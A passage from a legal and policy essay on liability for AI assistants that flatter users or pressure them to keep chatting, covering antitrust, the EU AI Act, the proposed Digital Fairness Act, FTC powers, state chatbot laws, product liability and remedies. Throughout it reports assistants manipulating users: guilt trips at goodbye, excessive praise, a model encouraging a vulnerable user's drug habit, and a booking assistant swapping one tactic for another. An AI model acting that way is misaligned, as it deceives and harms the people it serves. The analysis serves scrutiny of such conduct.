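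The antitrust risk would rise if the supplier combined each company's confidential A/B test results and used them to train a reward model for all of them. If the combined results showed which appeals kept users from leaving, every client would learn from its competitors' private experiments. A plaintiff could compare this to the pooled hotel data, especially if all the companies knew about the arrangement. But the comparison would be incomplete, because knowing a rival's prices can make a hotel confident that nobody will undercut it, while knowing that users like praise may just help each company compete for them. The plaintiff would still need evidence suggesting that the companies had agreed to limit that competition.

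A common advertising network could also make assistants behave alike by paying their companies according to how long people chat. Each company would have its own contract and its own reason to lengthen conversations, so the payments alone would not establish an agreement among the companies. But if the network told each company that all the other partners had promised to make it hard for users to leave, a company that then joined might have accepted an invitation to act together.

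The companies' contracts with the network could also raise antitrust problems even if the companies had no agreement with one another. A contract that required an assistant to plead with departing users would limit how that assistant's company could compete. Bea contrasted Cendyn's licences with contracts that impose such limits, such as one that sets a shop's minimum price. A court could examine the clause under the rule of reason, but the plaintiff would have to show an effect on the whole market, not just on one product.

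Several companion apps might run on the same base model. If their makers bought access independently, they would resemble the Las Vegas hotels. An app that sends the model's replies to users unchanged always follows its "recommendations", but the Las Vegas case suggests that even this doesn't prove the makers agreed with one another. As the pricing example showed, two sellers can profit when a shared model gives them the same advice, even if neither has promised to follow it.

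How the model's supplier uses data could be further evidence of an agreement. If the supplier trained the model on confidential records from every app, told the makers that it did so, and assured each that the others would use the same engagement settings, the facts would resemble the Atlantic City allegations much more closely. If it only trained on the pooled records and gave no assurance, the result would be less predictable. The Third Circuit relied on several allegations together, and it warned against treating every industry whose companies use the same software as a conspiracy.

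The American Antitrust Institute, which supported the Atlantic City guests, argues more broadly that rivals who use the same software provider can collude tacitly without direct communication. The argument is right as economics, and it could make a court more willing to consider unfamiliar kinds of evidence. But the court still required an agreement, and its decision would not make separately trained assistants liable merely because they resemble each other.

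### The suit over an alleged slowdown pact

The requirement for an agreement can also affect companies that want to reduce the harm from AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the United States.

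The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing development to improve safety. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, expressed agreement the same day. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs describe this as an agreement to "pace the frontier".

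An exchange of public statements can be evidence of an agreement, since the law doesn't require competitors to meet in secret. But a company can agree that the industry ought to slow down without promising to slow down itself, so the plaintiffs have to make such a promise plausible. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, that mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the companies did slow down together, this statement could support the argument that each acted against its own interests. It could equally explain why they were asking the government to act.

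In his essay, Amodei had recognized the antitrust problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start working on giving the public confidence. The plaintiffs object to what they call collective restraint, but not to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, or to any company slowing down on its own. Huamani reports that an exemption would face political opposition, including from the Republican senator Josh Hawley.

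The companies may find it hard to defend an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding for their services, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had chosen competition as the general rule. A slowdown agreement might have other justifications, and the companies may be able to show that they never agreed to slow down.

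The same problem would arise if AI companies met and promised to stop flattering users. Even in case A, where such a promise could benefit the public, competitors would be agreeing to withhold something their customers reward. That agreement would be easier to challenge under Section 1 than flattery each company had adopted separately. A company could lawfully make its own assistant franker and accept losing users, or all of them could ask lawmakers for a rule that applied to everyone.

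## Liability when no agreement exists

If three companies separately train their assistants to plead with departing users, they probably aren't liable under antitrust law. They might be liable under other laws that apply to how each company treats its own users. Under these laws, following common practice is seldom a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios.

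### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that have been illegal since February 2025. The first, in Article 5(1)(a), is manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines divide the ban into four conditions, all of which a regulator must establish. The legal text, which INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, contains these elements:

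- A company puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

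Although the ban's wording includes "purposefully", it could cover tactics that a company's model picked up by accident from training on users' approval. The European Parliament widened the ban to cover harmful effects that nobody intended, and DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the draft guidelines as requiring no human intent to deceive.

The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls "significant harm" ambiguous. In the companion-app experiments, even the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people for less than two minutes, and a delay that short is unlikely to count as significant harm. The same tactic might qualify if it kept a lonely teenager awake every night for months. An assistant that encouraged a vulnerable user's drug habit, as the model trained on simulated users did, would be a much clearer case.

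Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act does not itself give injured users a right to compensation.

### Unfair practices and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) doesn't require significant harm, so it could cover milder tactics. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort an average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also prohibits misleading claims and aggressive practices, including undue influence, in which a trader exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer.

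These rules are easy to apply to an assistant that pressures someone into buying a subscription. They are harder to apply to a free companion app that makes a user feel guilty for leaving, because she hasn't bought anything. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act that would settle this point. The proposal confirms that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that this law protects (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

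Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover companion apps too small for the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. A blacklist of ten practices includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which resembles an app that urges users to stay whenever they say goodbye. Regulators would still have to decide whether a chatbot's sentence is part of an interface's design.

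Article 17 deals with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among them. A leaked draft also covered AI systems that prolong use by simulating relationships, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered switching them off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Among people who told the Commission they supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that users opt in.

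An off switch may do little for the people who need it most, since someone attached to a companion is unlikely to look for a way to make it less affectionate. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, proposed a stricter rule that would presume addictive design unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling.

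The proposal also changes how the law describes vulnerable consumers. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new text adds misfortunes or circumstances grave enough to impair a person's judgment, which could include a recent bereavement. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion and loneliness can also change how people respond to pressure, but these may not be grave enough to count.

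The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. If they adopt the proposal, it will apply 12 months after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself.

### What the FTC can do

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

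A company that advertised honest feedback while training its assistant to praise every plan might be guilty of deception. The unfairness test suits hidden tactics better than obvious ones, because a user whom an assistant has singled out as gullible can hardly avoid a tactic she doesn't recognize. If a chatbot begs her to stay, she can close the app. The FTC could bring the same case against several companies in turn without proving any connection between them. But individuals can't sue under Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers.

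In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, but the agency also asked how the companies make money from user engagement and how they test for harm. The agency is using its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the inquiry is not an accusation that anyone broke the law.

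The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that he expected to publish the report in 2027. He wants to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases, and to rely on existing rules about deception and unfairness. In October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had since subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. The subpoenas concern safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and may not cover persuasion.

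### State laws on companion chatbots

Without waiting for the FTC, at least seven states had enacted specific limits on how chatbots interact with minors by June 2026, according to MLex.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. A company that offers a companion chatbot must tell users that it is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York also requires regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

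Neither law does much about persuasion tactics. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that requirement. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, addresses such tactics much more directly. For minors but not adults, it prohibits manipulative engagement techniques, including excessive praise designed to prolong use and simulated loneliness or guilt when the user tries to leave.

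### When is a harmful design a defective product?

People who have suffered harm can sue for compensation. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful-death suits against AI companies by June 2026, and Florida's attorney general had also sued OpenAI and its chief executive.

Many of these suits rely on product liability. A manufacturer can be liable for a dangerously defective design even if nobody intended harm, and under some versions of the rule even if it took reasonable care. But the law developed around physical goods such as cars and ladders, so courts first have to decide whether an app is a product.

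In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the maker of Character.AI. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the mother's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly design, and a single line of dialogue looks more like expression. A trained tendency to plead with users falls somewhere between the two. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether such a tendency counts as design or expression.

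Courts have disagreed about social media too. In 2023, a federal judge in California considered the platforms' features one by one. She allowed product liability claims over some, such as weak parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred claims over others. That 1996 law shields online services from liability for what other people post. The same year, a state judge in Los Angeles rejected the product liability claims against social media companies but let the plaintiffs argue that the companies had been negligent. Section 230 may protect AI companies less, since their own models write the replies.

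The first verdict in the Los Angeles cases came in March 2026. A young woman said that features of Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. It added $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a plaintiff can win damages from two companies that used similar designs without proving that they had agreed to use them.

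A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law. The state did not have to show how much Meta had harmed any particular child.

### Several assistants and one injured person

Suppose a man tells three assistants that he wants to stop taking his heart medicine. Each praises him for trusting his instincts, he stops, and he ends up in hospital. (Someone who lost her savings on a flattered business plan would have a weaker case, because US courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.)

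A plaintiff normally has to prove but-for causation, meaning that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose encouragement from any two of the three assistants would have been enough to make the man stop taking his medicine. If any one of them had not encouraged him, he would still have stopped because of the other two. None of the three is therefore a but-for cause, although he would have kept taking the medicine if all three had advised him to.

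The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has an example with the same structure. Three people independently lean on a parked car, which rolls over a cliff. Any two would have been enough to push it. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes. A court that followed it could treat the three assistants the same way, if the man could prove that their encouragement combined in this way.

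Proving that an assistant caused a particular person's decision may be difficult, since persuasion usually changes only how likely people are to do something. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 similar patients would stop taking their medicine anyway, and 50 stop after talking to a flattering assistant. The assistant is responsible for 20 of the 50, so without further evidence there is a 40% chance that it caused any one patient's decision. A plaintiff usually has to show a chance above 50%, which would require more than 60 patients to stop. If all 50 patients sued, the company could win every case even though its assistant caused 20 of them to stop. A regulator that judges a practice by its overall effect wouldn't have to prove which patients the assistant influenced.

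A court could also hold each company responsible for what the others did. Under the doctrine of concerted action, companies that pursue a common plan, or knowingly give each other substantial help in wrongdoing, can each be liable for the whole injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court refused to apply this doctrine to drug companies merely because they had relied on one another's tests and imitated one another's marketing. Otherwise, almost any manufacturer could be liable for its whole industry's products. An AI company that studied a rival's assistant and imitated its tactics would probably be in the same position.

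The court did find another way to help the plaintiff. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell blamed it for her cancer. Around 200 companies had made DES, often from an identical formula. So many years had passed that she couldn't identify which company had made her mother's pills. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it hadn't made those pills.

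Suppose the harm is $10 million and five companies supply the whole market. The last two columns show what could happen if the injured person had used only C and E, and a jury divided the blame based partly on her chat logs.

| Company | Market share | Payment by market share | Share of blame from the evidence | Payment by blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $4 million | 0% | $0 |
| B | 25% | $2.5 million | 0% | $0 |
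| C | 20% | $2 million | 30% | $3 million |
| D | 10% | $1 million | 0% | $0 |
| E | 5% | $0.5 million | 70% | $7 million |

Over many cases, paying by market share can make a company pay for the harm it caused, even if the payments look unfair in a single case. If 100 people suffered the same harm and A supplied 40 of them, A would owe $4 million to each of the 100, or $400 million in total. It would owe the same total if it paid $10 million to each of the 40. But victims may not recover everything, because California later decided that companies pay only their own shares. If only A, B and C were in court, each plaintiff would get $8.5 million.

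The doctrine is a poor fit for assistants because chat logs can usually identify the product. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) describes the long series of ChatGPT logs that 16-year-old Adam Raine left when he died by suicide, so his family knew which company's product he had used. If the logs showed that an injured person had never used A, B or D, those companies could escape liability even under *Sindell*.

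Assistants also aren't interchangeable in the way that pills made from the same formula are. One may flatter far more than another, and a single assistant may treat two users differently. Market share doesn't show which assistant a person used most or what it told them.

Logs don't solve the causation problem, because they record what the assistant wrote but not why the user acted on it. They can also be lost or sold. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports a $10 million bid for a package that includes the Character.AI app and its users' chat histories. Market-share liability might make more sense if logs had been lost and several apps had run on the same unmodified model. Even then, a plaintiff could sue the model's supplier instead.

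The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers another way to deal with several defendants. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers software and medically recognized psychological harm. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them. That company can then try to recover the others' shares.

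### Matching the remedy to the cause

People are compensated only after they are harmed, and when many people each suffer a small harm, there may never be a lawsuit. Rules that change how companies build assistants could prevent more harm, but a rule's effect depends on why the assistants share a tactic.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a specific tactic | The behaviour itself, whatever its cause | Models may learn a tactic that the ban doesn't name |
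| Limits on engagement rewards | Shared incentives | Habits from training text remain |
| Disclosure to users | Shared incentives, if informed users leave | Users may ignore it |
| More varied model suppliers | Shared origins | Similar rewards can still make different models alike |

A ban on a specific tactic, such as guilt trips after a goodbye, is practical because an inspector can test for the tactic without access to the company's training records. The ban also helps in case A of the earlier game, because no company has to be the only one to give up manipulation. But a model can swap one tactic for another, as the booking assistant did in the experiment with simulated users, so regulators would have to keep looking for substitutes.

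Limits on engagement rewards would act earlier. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement, which suggests changing what companies reward as well as what users see. A rule could prohibit companies from training assistants on session length or return visits. It would also have to cover the A/B tests that companies use to choose which version to release, and it would miss flattery that assistants learn because raters like it.

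The evidence for disclosure is weaker. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce its effect on their judgment. A label that described a specific tactic might work better, since people who noticed an attempt to manipulate them were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Public disclosure could do harm in case B. If companies had to publish their reward weights, each could check whether its rivals were still flattering users, which would make tacit collusion easier to sustain. Disclosing the weights only to regulators would avoid this problem.

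More varied suppliers would help most if assistants were alike because they ran on the same model or had learned from the same model's outputs. A large buyer, such as a school system, could choose assistants with different origins.

### Free speech, vague rules and common standards

In the United States, a company could argue that its assistant's replies are protected speech and that users have a right to receive them. Conway was not prepared to accept this at an early stage of the *Garcia* case, but she didn't rule it out. A ban on excessive praise is especially vulnerable to this argument, because a violation would depend on what the assistant says. A limit on training rewards may be easier to defend, though the company could reply that training is how it decides what the assistant says. Courts have accepted some limits on engagement. In 2025, a federal appeals court let stand most of California's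 law on addictive social media feeds for minors, but blocked a provision on displaying like counts.

Critics also say the definitions are too vague. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category and says the European Commission had no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It asks whether a rule against "excessive" use would also cover books and television. This criticism is a good reason for rules to define the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's condition. An inspector can then check whether a chatbot claims to be hurt when a user leaves, and doesn't have to decide whether anyone is addicted. Flattery is harder to define this way because some praise is deserved. A company that feared fines might train its assistant to be cold even to people who needed encouragement.

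States could also adopt many different definitions. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without meaningfully protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

A single national standard would be simpler, but it could make assistants more alike. Suppose five assistants with equal numbers of users each push opinion by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the pushes are independent, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.9. Now suppose every company trains on the same official set of approved answers, which lowers each assistant's standard deviation to 1 but makes all five push by the same amount in the same direction. The average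 then also has a standard deviation of 1, so the assistants' combined effect on the public is typically slightly larger, even though each one is less biased.

The risk is greatest when a regulator prescribes what assistants should say, or when every company trains on the same official test. A ban on pleading with departing users carries less risk because each company still writes its own goodbye message.
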